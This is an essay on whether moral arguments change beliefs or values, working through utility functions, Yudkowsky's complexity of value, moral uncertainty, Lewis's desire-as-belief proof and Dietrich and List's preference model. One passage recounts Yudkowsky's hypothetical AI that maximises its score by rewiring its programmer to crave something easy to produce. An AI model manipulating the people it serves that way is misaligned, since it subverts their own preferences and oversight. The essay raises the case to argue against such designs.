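# Do arguments change people's values? Fixed utility functions, reprogrammable value systems and simplicity in ethics

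## The two views and the concepts behind them

When a moral argument changes what someone does, it may have changed their beliefs about the world or what they care about. Which of these it changed is a question for ethics, because the answer bears on what moral argument can achieve. It is also a question for decision theory, the study of how beliefs and preferences combine in a choice.

Suppose a woman eats meat, hears an argument about farm animals, and switches to beans. A dinner of meat gives her 4 units more enjoyment than a dinner of beans, but causes 10 units of harm if the animals can suffer. At first she thinks there is a 0.3 probability that they can. She multiplies the possible harm by its probability, so meat scores 4 − 0.3 × 10 = +1 relative to beans, and she eats it. The argument she hears may be mostly evidence, such as facts about the nervous systems of pigs or the behaviour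 of injured hens. If it raises her probability to 0.6, the expected harm rises to 6, meat scores 4 − 6 = −2, and she stops eating it, even though she cares about suffering exactly as much as before.

Her change of diet has another possible explanation. She may learn nothing new about animals, so her probability stays at 0.3, but start giving harm to animals twice as much weight as before. Meat then scores 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −2, the same as under the first explanation, and she stops eating it. Someone who knew only what she ate before and after could not tell which explanation was correct.

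Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) argues against attempts to reduce morality to one principle. In a comment on the essay, a reader described two general views that correspond roughly to these explanations. On the fixed-function view, each of us has a "hardcoded" utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that nothing can alter, so an argument can change only a person's beliefs about the world and her knowledge of what she already values. On the reprogrammable view, an argument can also change what she values for its own sake, or how much each of those things counts.

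Moral arguments can change what people do even if their utility functions are fixed. The woman whose probability rose to 0.6 kept her utility function, yet a moral argument changed her diet. The fixed-function view excludes only arguments that work by changing how much an animal's suffering matters to her. The commenter's claim that arguments about moral values appear meaningless on this view, because nobody can change their own values, is therefore too broad as stated, though the commenter probably had only arguments of that kind in mind.

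### Utility functions

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers the option with the higher expected number, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the dinner example, we can assign 0 to beans, 4 to meat from animals that cannot suffer, and 4 − 10 = −6 to meat from animals that can. If the probability that the animals can suffer is 0.3, the expected number for meat is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = +1, as before.

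In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit such a scheme if they meet four conditions, now known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. First, she can compare any two options, either preferring one or finding them equally good. Second, her preferences do not run in a circle, so if she prefers lentils to beans and beans to rice, she prefers lentils to rice. Third, if she ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as getting the middling one for certain. Fourth, if she prefers meat to beans, she also prefers a coin toss between meat and soup to a coin toss between beans and soup, since both tosses offer the same chance of soup.

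Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as though she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem is about the pattern of her preferences. It does not imply that her brain holds a table of numbers, or that real people meet the conditions. Another reader of *Fake Utility Functions* complained that nobody had argued for the assumption that the human "program" contains a coherent utility function. The complaint applies equally to the two views above, since both start from the assumption that a person has one.

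The zero and the size of the unit are also arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Only the order of the outcomes and their relative spacing matter. Multiplying all three numbers by 10 and adding 50 gives beans 50, harmless meat 90 and harmful meat −10. Meat then has an expected utility of 60 when the probability of suffering is 0.3 and 30 when it is 0.6, against 50 for beans, so the woman makes the same choices as before. In the original numbers, the step from beans up to harmless meat is 4, and the step from harmful meat up to harmless meat is 10. The ratio of these steps, 0.4, is the probability of suffering at which she would be indifferent between the two dinners, and it stays the same when the zero or the unit changes.

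This makes the question of whether her utility function changed precise. When she learned about pigs, her estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.6, past a tipping point that stayed at 0.4. When she doubled the weight on harm, her estimate stayed at 0.3 and the tipping point fell below it, from 4/10 to 4/20, because the utility of harmful meat fell from −6 to −16. Halving the weight on enjoyment would have been the same change as doubling the weight on harm. The score would be 2 − 3 = −1 instead of −2, but only because halving the weight on enjoyment puts every score on a scale half as large.

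### Terminal and instrumental values

Beliefs and values are separate inputs to the calculation. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) traced the separation to David Hume, who observed in 1739 that writers pass without warning from how things are to how they ought to be. In modern terms, the contributor wrote, an agent's utility function contains information that its beliefs do not. For example, a 0.3 probability that a pig can suffer does not determine whether its suffering would count for 10, for 20, or for nothing.

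Many of what people call their values, however, depend on beliefs. A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something she values because she believes it leads to something else she values. If the woman avoids meat to spare animals pain, avoiding meat is an instrumental value for her, while sparing them pain may be a terminal one. If she became convinced that animals feel nothing, she would no longer value avoiding meat for that reason, but she would value sparing animals pain just as much as before. Both views allow for this and differ only over terminal values and the weights among them.

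### Yudkowsky's claim that values are many and complex

Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and human rationality, aimed the essay at people who believed they had found the one simple goal to build into a superintelligent machine. He answered that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that the human one, insofar as people have values at all, has a great many. He described it as having high Kolmogorov complexity, which means roughly that even the shortest computer program that could produce it would be long. He wrote that one should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits.

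Yudkowsky's evidence comes partly from love and partly from evolution. A parent's love for a child, a child's for a parent, and the love between a man and a woman are different values, and people do not reach any of them by reasoning from another. A mother can love her daughter without doing moral philosophy. Natural selection favoured many separate drives that tended to spread genes, and people act on those drives, which Yudkowsky called "a thousand shards of desire". He complained that people hear evolutionary psychology as the theory that humans try to maximise their reproductive fitness, which he considered the opposite of what it teaches.

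This claim is about terminal values, not instrumental ones. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, an article on the website that developed around Yudkowsky's essays, grants that a simple rule can account for many human choices, since the desire to survive alone produces innumerable actions and subgoals. But people want more than survival, and the thesis is that a long list of values remains after one has traced every instrumental value back to the terminal values it serves. In a later article also called *Complexity of value* (2016), Yudkowsky applied the thesis to AI, writing that an AI that must act well without consulting people any further would need preferences containing a large amount of data.

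A long list can be simple. A very short program can print the even numbers, though they never end. Having many values therefore implies complexity only if the values don't follow from one another or from a common rule. The examples of love do support the claim that they don't, but they show most directly how people think. A mother doesn't derive her love from a principle, but a theorist could still claim to have found a short description that covers it.

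Yudkowsky's test for such theorists was to check which value they use to justify the other. He imagined someone who holds that complexity is the only thing worth wanting. Asked about maternal love, this person replies that a machine that wanted complexity would notice how complicated the bond between parent and child is, and would therefore encourage mothers to love their children. Yudkowsky objected that this reply recommends complexity because it preserves maternal love, which shows that love is the person's terminal value. Someone who valued only complexity would defend maternal love by its contribution to complexity, and would lose interest in it if the relationship became simpler.

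### The proposal in the comment

The commenter did not dispute any of this as a description of people, but denied that it settles what they ought to value. A descriptive model covers what a person values and how she chooses, and a normative model covers what she ought to value or do. When Yudkowsky said that human morality is complicated, he was himself speaking only of descriptive theories. The commenter therefore thought low complexity could still be a criterion for judging normative models, as it is for scientists judging descriptive models of the universe.

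The commenter relied on the reprogrammable view for the set of candidates to which the criterion applies. If argument can change a person's utility function, she could end up with any of a range of functions. The commenter described this range, the admissible set, as "the moral systems you can bring yourself to believe". A moral system is a general account of what is right or good, such as utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to bring about as much well-being as possible. The commenter proposed applying Occam's razor, the preference for simpler accounts, and treating the admissible system with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity as the "correct" one.

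The commenter also sketched a model of what the admissible set might look like. Suppose that a person contains several value systems, each with its own utility function, and that argument can change only the weights that combine them. Her overall utility function is then

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one (mathematicians call this a convex combination). The woman in the example has two value systems, one concerned with enjoyment and one with animals. At first each has a weight of 1/2, and meat scores 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 3 = +0.5. When the weight on animals doubles relative to the other, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3, and meat scores 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 3 = −0.67. These are the earlier +1 and −2 in different units. Arbitrary units cause some trouble for the model, though. Doubling every number in the animal system has the same effect as doubling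 its relative weight, so it means little to say that a person weighs two systems equally until someone has fixed a scale for each.

In this model, the simplicity rule picks the weights that give U the shortest description. The commenter conceded that real people may not combine their value systems by definite weights, in which case their choices would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Such a person has no overall utility function for the rule to revise, so applying the rule would give her one for the first time.

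Another reader of the essay reported trying something similar on a small scale. They set out to state their personal morality in as few explicit values as possible, then looked closely at where the short version failed to match the morality they actually had. Often, though not always, they concluded that their actual morality should change, rather than the short version.

### How people change and what they should adopt

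The proposal combines a psychological question about how a person's values change with an ethical question about which values she should adopt, and the two have separate answers. Someone could accept the reprogrammable view and choose among the admissible moral systems by a criterion other than simplicity, such as impartiality. The fact that weights can change also doesn't favour any direction of change. A skilled speaker for the meat industry might persuade the woman to halve her concern for animals, which would put meat at 4 − 1.5 = +2.5. The reprogrammable view would describe that conversion just as well as the other one.

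If she uses her own values to choose between the old weights and the new, each set will tend to favour itself. Under her original weights, and with her probability still at 0.3, she would lose 1 unit at every dinner by becoming a person who refuses meat, so she has a reason to resist the change. Every meat dinner she used to eat was a loss of 2 under the new weights. One commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* generalised this resistance, arguing that an agent that maximises a utility function will never knowingly change it and is in that sense "motivationally frozen". Simplicity is attractive as a way to choose because it belongs to neither set of weights, but she would still need a reason to use it.

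The philosopher Toby Ord drew a related distinction in the same discussion. Yudkowsky had argued that happiness is not the only thing people aim at. Ord replied that few utilitarians think it is, and that their claim is about what makes a life go better for the person living it. He imagined someone with a brain malfunction who sincerely aims to have less happiness, less knowledge and fewer friends. Ord argued that such a life is bad for this person even though they value it. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse to have his brain rewired to enjoy an illusion of scientific discovery, and that he regarded this as a serious moral decision. He asked why he should not reply "No" to someone who told him that only happiness was good for him, whether he believed it or not.

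Ord was right that a long list of human aims does not refute a simple theory of the good. But he admitted that he had offered no positive argument for his own theory, and until someone does, Yudkowsky's "No" is a fair response. One participant suggested that such an argument might rest on objective moral facts. If these exist, people can reason about them as physicists reason about noisy measurements, choosing the simple law and attributing the remaining scatter to error. Without such facts, it is unclear what the error would be about. The commenter who proposed the simplicity rule put "correct" in quotation marks both times and did not explain what a person would be getting wrong if she settled on a more complicated set of weights.

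## How a fixed utility function can account for persuasion

Even if nobody's terminal values can change, an argument can correct a person's mistakes about cause and effect, about what she values, and about what morality requires. How much arguments can change depends on what is supposed to stay fixed, and defenders of the fixed-function view disagree about what that is.

### Arguments about means

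David Hume held that desires set our ends and that reason helps us find the means. In his second *Enquiry* he imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy and, if pressed, that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because avoiding pain is an ultimate end. An argument can affect every step of this chain except the last. If someone convinced him that exercise was ruining his knees, he would stop exercising but hate pain as much as before.

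The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, quotes this passage and turns the idea into a formula. The value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ).

Here r(o) is the value she places on o for its own sake, and each Impact term is the difference she believes o makes to the expected value of some other outcome. His example is a woman, Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her, staying well is worth 0, and the injection itself is worth −5 because it hurts. If she believes the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 30% to 10%, its impact is −10 − (−30) = +20, and being vaccinated is worth +15 to her. If she believes it does nothing, being vaccinated is worth −5. A doctor who convinces her that it works raises the total from −5 to +15 without changing any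 of the r terms.

The value of each x comes from the same formula, so one corrected belief can change a person's attitude to many things at once. Someone who learns that a charity is fraudulent may stop valuing its fundraising dinners, the election of its chairman and her own monthly donation. This could look to an observer like a change of character.

De Font-Reaulx complains that an ordinary utility function leaves this structure out. It records that Miriam prefers being vaccinated, and by how much, but not that she prefers it because of the flu. A function that assigns a number to "vaccinated" changes when the doctor convinces her. The function stays the same only if its outcomes are specific enough to include everything she cares about, such as "vaccinated and well" and "vaccinated and ill". So anyone who claims that a person's utility function is fixed has to mean one defined over outcomes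 this specific.

He also concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, citing Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* for the opposite view. His evidence is that we can predict the values of people we have never met. For instance, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. But this prediction relies on tracing the dislike of scorpions back to health and bodily integrity. It shows that a great many values derive from more basic ones, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's thesis, but it doesn't show how many basic ones there are.

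### Values a person had misdescribed

Some arguments change what people do without giving them new information about the outside world. In a case from David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), a philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be good, all things considered. Lewis's opponent concludes that your belief moved you to act against all your desires. Lewis replies that desires can be warm or cold. You look forward with pleasure to having Neiss as a colleague, and you feel no such warmth about hiring the best candidate, but you still want to do it.

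Now suppose a colleague had to talk you into this vote. Beforehand, you would have said you wanted only pleasant company. She reminds you how angry you were when another department hired its chairman's friend, and you realise you care about merit more than you had thought. On the fixed-function view, she has corrected your description of your desires without changing the desires themselves.

People can also mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* suggested that those who take up ascetic philosophies change only their instrumental values, and that people often wrongly convince themselves that they have various terminal values. The reader added that this would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to test.

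Persuasion is difficult to explain with a fixed utility function partly because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function only summarises a person's preferences. Before the conversation you would have voted for Neiss, and you learned nothing new about either candidate during it. The function that summarised your preferences then is different from the one that summarises them now. To maintain that nothing changed, a defender of the fixed-function view needs a second function that underlies your preferences but that your preferences can fail to reflect.

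In some cases the defender can avoid this by treating self-knowledge as an ordinary belief. Perhaps you did not know that you would badly regret a weak appointment, and your colleague convinced you that you would. Regret is then one of the outcomes, and you have revised its probability. This explanation works less well if you came to think that merit matters whether or not you would regret ignoring it.

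### Uncertainty about moral theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat such changes of mind as changes of belief about morality itself. In their first example, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She may know all the relevant facts about the nets and still not know whether she is obliged to buy them, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord represent her uncertainty as credences, or degrees of belief, in different moral theories.

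They describe a "morally conscientious" person, who prefers doing right to doing wrong and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. This preference can stay the same throughout her life. An argument changes how likely she thinks different moral theories are to be true, and so changes her choices.

Another of their examples shows how this works. Susan is a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial would restore her to half of full welfare, giving it all to Charlotte would cure her completely, and splitting it equally would leave each at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan is sure that one should add up welfare, but she gives 50% credence to the theory that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and 50% to the theory that it counts as much as a human's.

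| Option | Value if chimpanzees count for nothing | Value if they count equally | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial has the highest expected value, even though Susan is certain that it is not the best option, because each theory ranks another option slightly higher. Its expected value remains the highest as long as her credence in equality is between about 2% and 96%. An argument that raised her credence from 50% to 90% would therefore change her opinion a lot without changing her decision. An argument that raised it from 1% to 5% would lead her to split the vial instead of giving it all to Anne.

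The case also shows why argument can be useful to someone whose aim cannot change. If Susan could settle the question for certain before acting, she would expect to achieve 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75, which is 1.5 more than she expects from splitting the vial now. So she has a reason to seek out moral arguments and even to pay for them. MacAskill and colleagues imagine her paying $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought about the matter at length. On both theories, buying the letter is worse than giving the vial straight to the right patient, but she doesn't know which patient that is. An agent that would resist any change to its utility function can therefore still welcome arguments if it takes them as evidence about how to achieve what it already wants.

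The averaging works here because both theories count human welfare in the same way, which gives them a common unit. Averaging is impossible for theories without a common unit, and the book develops other methods for them. The book is about how people ought to decide when they are unsure, so the claim that all moral persuasion works like this goes beyond it.

That step faces what MacAskill and colleagues call the fetishism objection, which they consider the strongest of the five they discuss. According to this objection, a good person cares about her friends and patients themselves, not merely about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose an argument convinces Susan that chimpanzees matter, and she grows attached to one named Charlotte. Years later she decides the argument was bad but still cannot bear to see Charlotte suffer. Her concern remains after the belief that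 produced it is gone, so it no longer looks like a means of doing right.

### Lewis's argument that desire cannot simply track belief

Moral uncertainty can explain persuasion only if a person's desires follow her beliefs about what is good. Lewis proved that desires cannot follow these beliefs in the simplest possible way. He was defending Hume's view that only desire moves us, against opponents who hold that believing something is good can necessarily bring a matching desire.

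Let A be a proposition, such as that the department hires Meane, and let Å ("A-halo") be the proposition that A is good. Write P for a person's credences and V for the strength of her desires, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for a rational person,

V(A) = P(Å).

If she is 70% sure that hiring Meane would be good, she wants it to degree 0.7. Lewis assumed that Å has the same content no matter who considers it or what they believe.

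He also assumed that rational people update their credences in the standard Bayesian way, so after learning E, a person's credence in any other proposition equals her earlier credence in it conditional on E. The thesis must hold both before and after such learning. The last assumption, called invariance, is that merely learning that A is true does not change how much she desires A.

Bradley and List (2009) give a short version of the proof in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. Before an agent learns A, her desire for it equals P(Å), her credence that A is good. After she learns A, her desire equals P(Å | A), her credence that A is good given that A is true. By invariance, P(Å | A) = P(Å), so her credence that A is good must be independent of whether A is true.

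Ordinary evidence can break this equality. Suppose you think it 50% likely that the department will hire Meane and 50% likely that hiring him would be good, and you regard the two questions as independent. The four combinations of answers then have a probability of 1/4 each. A reliable colleague tells you that at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false, and the other three now have a probability of 1/3 each. Hiring Meane is good in two of them, so P(Å) has risen to 2/3. But the department hires him in only two, and hiring him is good in one of those, so P(Å | A) is still 1/2. The thesis now requires you to desire his appointment to degree 2/3, but the thesis together with invariance requires 1/2. Lewis was unwilling to give up Bayesian updating, so he rejected the thesis.

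Several philosophers have blamed invariance instead. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that invariance conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using, Richard Jeffrey's, in which V(A) is usually taken to measure how welcome the news of A would be. If you are almost certain to survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news, so its value is close to neutral. Learning that A is true therefore does change V(A). Bradley and List add that if the truth of A is evidence about whether A is good, it is not surprising that learning A changes how much a person wants it. They also show that a restricted form of the thesis is consistent with invariance for someone whose factual and moral beliefs are entirely independent, as long as she learns only facts that have no bearing on morality. Real moral persuasion often doesn't meet these conditions. If you hear that a colleague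 whose judgement you admire voted for Meane, you learn something about what will happen and probably also about what would be good.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept Lewis's proof but deny that Å must have a fixed content. They let it depend on the credences and desires of the person thinking about A. When your colleague's news changes your credences, Å may then become a different proposition, and the proof no longer applies because it assumes that Å stays the same. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any desire, one can find a proposition that the person believes to exactly the same degree, but this is no reason to interpret the proposition as "A is good".

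Hájek and Pettit answer that some familiar ethical theories supply a reason. According to one kind of subjectivism, when I call something good I express the belief that I approve of it, so what I mean depends on my attitudes. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may hold that the right option for a person is the one that maximises expected goodness given her credences, so what is right for her depends on those credences. Subjectivism of this kind makes disagreement hard to explain, since one person's "I approve" and another's "I don't" can both be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can still treat such a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

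A simpler objection to the thesis would stand even if Lewis's proof failed. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives the example of two friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, so by the thesis you desire it to a degree near 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but a credence cannot exceed 1. Credence in goodness measures how sure you are that something is good, not how good it is.

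Susan's decision shows the same thing. Her credence that splitting the vial is the right option is zero, yet she has good reason to choose it. MacAskill and colleagues don't need the desire-as-belief thesis, because they average how good each option is according to each theory. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and argued that this is consistent with decision theory and acceptable to both Hume's followers and his opponents. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Among other ways around Lewis's own proof, *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests switching to causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by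 their effects and not by what they are evidence for. However, Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, found that versions of the proof also work in causal decision theory.

The explanation of persuasion fares better, though, than Lewis's result may suggest. Suppose someone's only terminal value is that what happens should be good, and she assigns utility 1 to worlds where it is and 0 to worlds where it isn't. By the ordinary expected-utility calculation, her desire for Meane's appointment is P(Å | A). In the example this is 1/2 both before and after the colleague speaks, so no contradiction arises. Her beliefs about goodness move her because she has a standing desire for what is good, which is a cold desire of the kind Lewis described.

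### A fixed question with an unknown answer

This standing desire stays the same only if "good" keeps its meaning. If "good" means "what I approve of", a person whose approval changes has started asking a different question rather than learning more about her original one. Hájek and Pettit's subjectivist way of avoiding Lewis's argument therefore does little to help someone who wants to describe persuasion as learning.

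Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Morality as Fixed Computation* with two imaginary calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first computes the sum of 2 and 3, and can get it wrong. The second computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2 + 3?", so whatever it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thought people resemble the first calculator when they ask what is right.

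Yudkowsky's reason comes from a problem in designing AI. A machine told to do what its programmer wants might assign 20 points to a future in which the programmer weakly desires X and has 20 units of it, and 60 points to one in which the programmer strongly desires Y and has 30 units. If Y is easier to make, as iron atoms might be, the machine will get its best score by altering the programmer to crave Y. Most of us would not call this a good future just because the altered programmer would be satisfied. He therefore argued that when we ask what is right, we are not asking what we will end up wanting.

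He suggested that we are asking a fixed question, something like how to keep our friends and our people from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun, plus around a thousand other things. Nobody can state the whole question, just as the calculator cannot print out its own circuits. A person therefore needs arguments to work out what her own question implies, much as a mathematician needs proofs to find out what follows from axioms she already accepts.

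Yudkowsky did not hold the strict fixed-function view. He wrote that moral arguments can modify our terminal values, and even what we count as a moral argument, although all of this grows out of a particular starting point. He thought the question or framework from which a person's terminal values develop was fixed.

Toby Ord, whose summary of Yudkowsky's position had prompted the essay, asked where each person's question comes from. He asked whether someone whose preferences change means something different by "should" before and after the change, or was mistaken at one of those times. Another reader imagined that someone had reprogrammed everybody to enjoy murder, and asked whether a well-designed AI should follow the old preferences or the new ones. When a third reader said he would not take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously, the second asked whether a visitor from 1800 would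 have been right to dismiss modern arguments against slavery for the same reason.

A fixed question could in principle distinguish persuasion from reprogramming. If the visitor from 1800 already wanted to prevent suffering but underestimated how much slaves suffered, abolition answers his own question better than slavery did, whereas the reprogramming replaces his question with another. But if his question was how to protect his own people, and it excluded slaves, abolition would replace his question too. We would have to know his question to tell which description fits him, and on Yudkowsky's account even he could not have told us what it was.

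### Constant tastes and accumulated experience

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) claimed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". The writer Gene Callahan (2001), in an essay with the same title, called this a startling interpretation of tastes, because someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would normally say that their tastes had changed.

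Stigler and Becker avoid that description by distinguishing the goods people buy from what they want to get out of them. In their account of music, the listener wants music appreciation, which she produces from her time and her skill:

U = U(M, Z), with M = f(t, S).

Here M is music appreciation, Z is everything else she enjoys, t is the time she spends on music, and S is her stock of musical knowledge and experience. S depends on her education and on how much music she has appreciated in the past. As S grows, each hour of listening produces more appreciation. She listens more because the same amount of appreciation now takes her less time, while the function U remains the same.

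Suppose an evening of music gives her S units of M, an evening spent on anything else gives her 2 units of Z, and U is simply M + Z. She starts with S = 1, and every evening of music adds 0.5. The first evening gives her only 1 unit, so she would have enjoyed something else more. The third gives her 2 units, the same as the alternative, and each later evening gives her more. Over ten evenings she gets 32.5 units from music, compared with 20 from other things.

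Argument can help her in two ways. A friend may change her beliefs by convincing her that music becomes more rewarding with practice, or a teacher may increase S directly by showing her how a fugue works. Some moral education resembles the teacher's help. A farmhand who learns to recognise signs of distress in animals may start to act on a concern he already had but could seldom apply. The comparison is limited, because the listener is trying to increase her own appreciation, while people who give money to strangers are not usually trying to appreciate strangers more.

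Stigler and Becker kept tastes fixed for methodological reasons. When economists explain a change in behaviour by a change in tastes, the explanation stops there, and the same explanation would fit any other behaviour. If they assume that tastes are constant, they have to look for changes in prices, incomes or skills, which they can often measure. This is a sensible policy, but the fact that these changes are easier to measure is not evidence that tastes really are constant.

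### The objection that a fixed function can fit anything

Critics can make the same complaint about fixed tastes. Let h be everything that has happened to a person so far, including every argument she has heard, and let x be anything she might do next. Define U(h, x) as 1 if x is what she actually does after h, and 0 otherwise. She maximises this function whatever she does. It stays the same whether she responds to a lecture on poverty by giving away half her income or by dismissing it and buying a boat. No behaviour could be evidence against such a function, and it doesn't help predict what she will do after the next lecture. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's framework unless someone can say which changes would not develop from a person's starting point.

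The best reply is to restrict what the function may depend on. In Stigler and Becker's model, the only parts of a listener's history that affect her enjoyment of music are her past appreciation and her education, and they affect it in a definite direction. In the numerical example, she cannot begin to prefer music and then return to her old habits while nothing else changes, so the model would be wrong if she did.

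Becker continued in this direction with Kevin Murphy in "A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988). ArtsJournal's *Gary Becker, the economic way of thinking and the arts* (2014) notes that many non-economists stop reading at Becker's assumption that people pursue their goals rationally, but defends the assumption because it generates interesting models and predictions. For example, if a government announces a cigarette tax a year in advance, a smoker who looks ahead will cut down before the price rises, because a habit she builds up now will be expensive to satisfy later. A smoker who responds only to her present cravings and today's price will wait. The model also implies that a smoker would never pay someone to lock her cigarettes away if nothing matters to her except what she consumes and the habit it builds, so a smoker who does pay is evidence against the model. Under the model, she has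 no reason to restrict her later choices, because she will still rank the options by the same utility function.

But these predictions come from the restrictions, and keeping the utility function fixed adds nothing to them. The music example could equally describe someone whose taste for an hour of music is S and grows by 0.5 every time she listens. The numbers and the choices would be the same. If the predictions came true, they would support the rule for how listening affects later listening, whether we call S a skill or a taste.

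A fixed-function account of moral persuasion needs restrictions of its own, and moral uncertainty provides one. If Susan updates her credences by Bayes' rule, she cannot expect an argument to raise or lower her confidence on average. Suppose she is now 50% confident that chimpanzees count equally, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the letter from her future self will raise this to 70%. Then she must think that in the remaining 40% of cases it will lower her confidence to 20% on average, since 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. If she expects a gifted speaker to leave her more convinced whatever arguments he uses, she cannot regard the change as learning from evidence.

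## How argument could change the values themselves

Suppose Susan goes to hear the gifted speaker anyway. He repeats facts she already knows and arguments she has already considered, but she comes home caring more about chimpanzees. Nothing she learned explains the change. On the reprogrammable view, the speech may have changed her values directly, but we would still need to explain how.

### Making a new property count

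Economists usually treat a person's underlying preferences as fixed, as Stigler and Becker do. In *Where do preferences come from?*, the decision theorists Dietrich and List (2010) let them vary. Any option has many properties, and a person considers only some of them. One buyer may choose a car because it is cheap and safe, and another because it will impress the neighbours. After suffering from gallstones, someone who used to choose rich food may care only about whether food is healthy. Dietrich and List call the set of properties that count for a person at a given time her motivational state, M.

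The model also contains a ranking of sets of properties, the weighing relation. To compare two options, the person lists the properties in M that each of them has, and prefers the option whose list ranks higher. In symbols, if x_M is the set of properties in M that option x has, then

x ≿_M y if and only if x_M ≥ y_M,

where ≿_M means "at least as good for her in state M" and ≥ is the weighing relation. M can change from one situation to the next, while the weighing relation stays the same.

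A dinner can be tasty, require the death of an animal, both or neither. Steak has both properties, lentil curry is only tasty, plain beans have neither, and liver, which this woman dislikes, only requires a death. Suppose her weighing relation ranks {tasty} first, then the empty set, then {tasty, death}, and {death} last.

| What counts for her | Her ranking of the dinners |
|---|---|
| Taste only | Curry and steak equal, then beans and liver equal |
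| Death only | Curry and beans equal, then steak and liver equal |
| Taste and death | Curry, beans, steak, liver |
| Neither | All four equal |

At first only taste counts, so she prefers steak to beans. Then someone describes a slaughterhouse to her, the animal's death starts to count too, and steak falls below beans. She had always known that steak comes from a dead animal, but the argument made that fact relevant to her choice.

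Dietrich and List do not offer a theory of moral argument. They leave psychologists to explain why a property starts to count, and mention attention, understanding and emotional response as possible explanations. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, add a step that suits moral argument well. In their model, when a property becomes salient, the person chooses whether to make it relevant. For example, if a campaigner forces a woman to think about slaughterhouses, she can still decide that they give her no reason to refuse steak.

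### The axioms and the theorem

Dietrich and List deduce from two axioms that one unchanging ranking lies behind all these preferences, an idea that might otherwise look arbitrary. The first axiom is that only the properties in her motivational state motivate her, so she is indifferent between options that have the same ones. The second is that when further properties start to count, her preference between two options stays the same if neither has any of the new properties. An argument about the death of animals, for example, cannot change how she ranks curry against beans.

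The theorem also requires that if M and M′ are both possible states for her, so is the state in which only the properties common to M and M′ count. Given this condition, a single weighing relation generates all her preferences if and only if they satisfy the two axioms.

Suppose x has the same salient properties in state M as x′ has in state M′, and likewise for y and y′. A single weighing relation can exist only if she ranks x and y in M the same way she ranks x′ and y′ in M′. Moving her from M to the state where only the properties salient in both M and M′ count drops only properties that neither x nor y has, so by the second axiom she ranks x and y as before. The same is true of x′ and y′ when she moves from M′. In the common state, x and x′ have the same salient properties, as do y and y′, so by the first axiom she is indifferent between x and x′ and between y and y′. She therefore ranks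 both pairs the same way.

The theorem fails without the condition on states. Dietrich and List construct a person for whom having P alone is better than having nothing when P and Q count, but worse than having nothing when P and R count. No single ranking fits both attitudes, yet she satisfies both axioms. She is never in a state where only P counts, and without that state the axioms cannot connect the two attitudes.

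A stronger version of the second axiom would also keep her preference unchanged between two options that both have the new property. She would then still prefer steak to liver whether or not the death of an animal counted. Dietrich and List do not require this, because properties can interact. Someone might find it more shameful to enjoy a meal that an animal died for than to eat it without pleasure, and so come to prefer liver.

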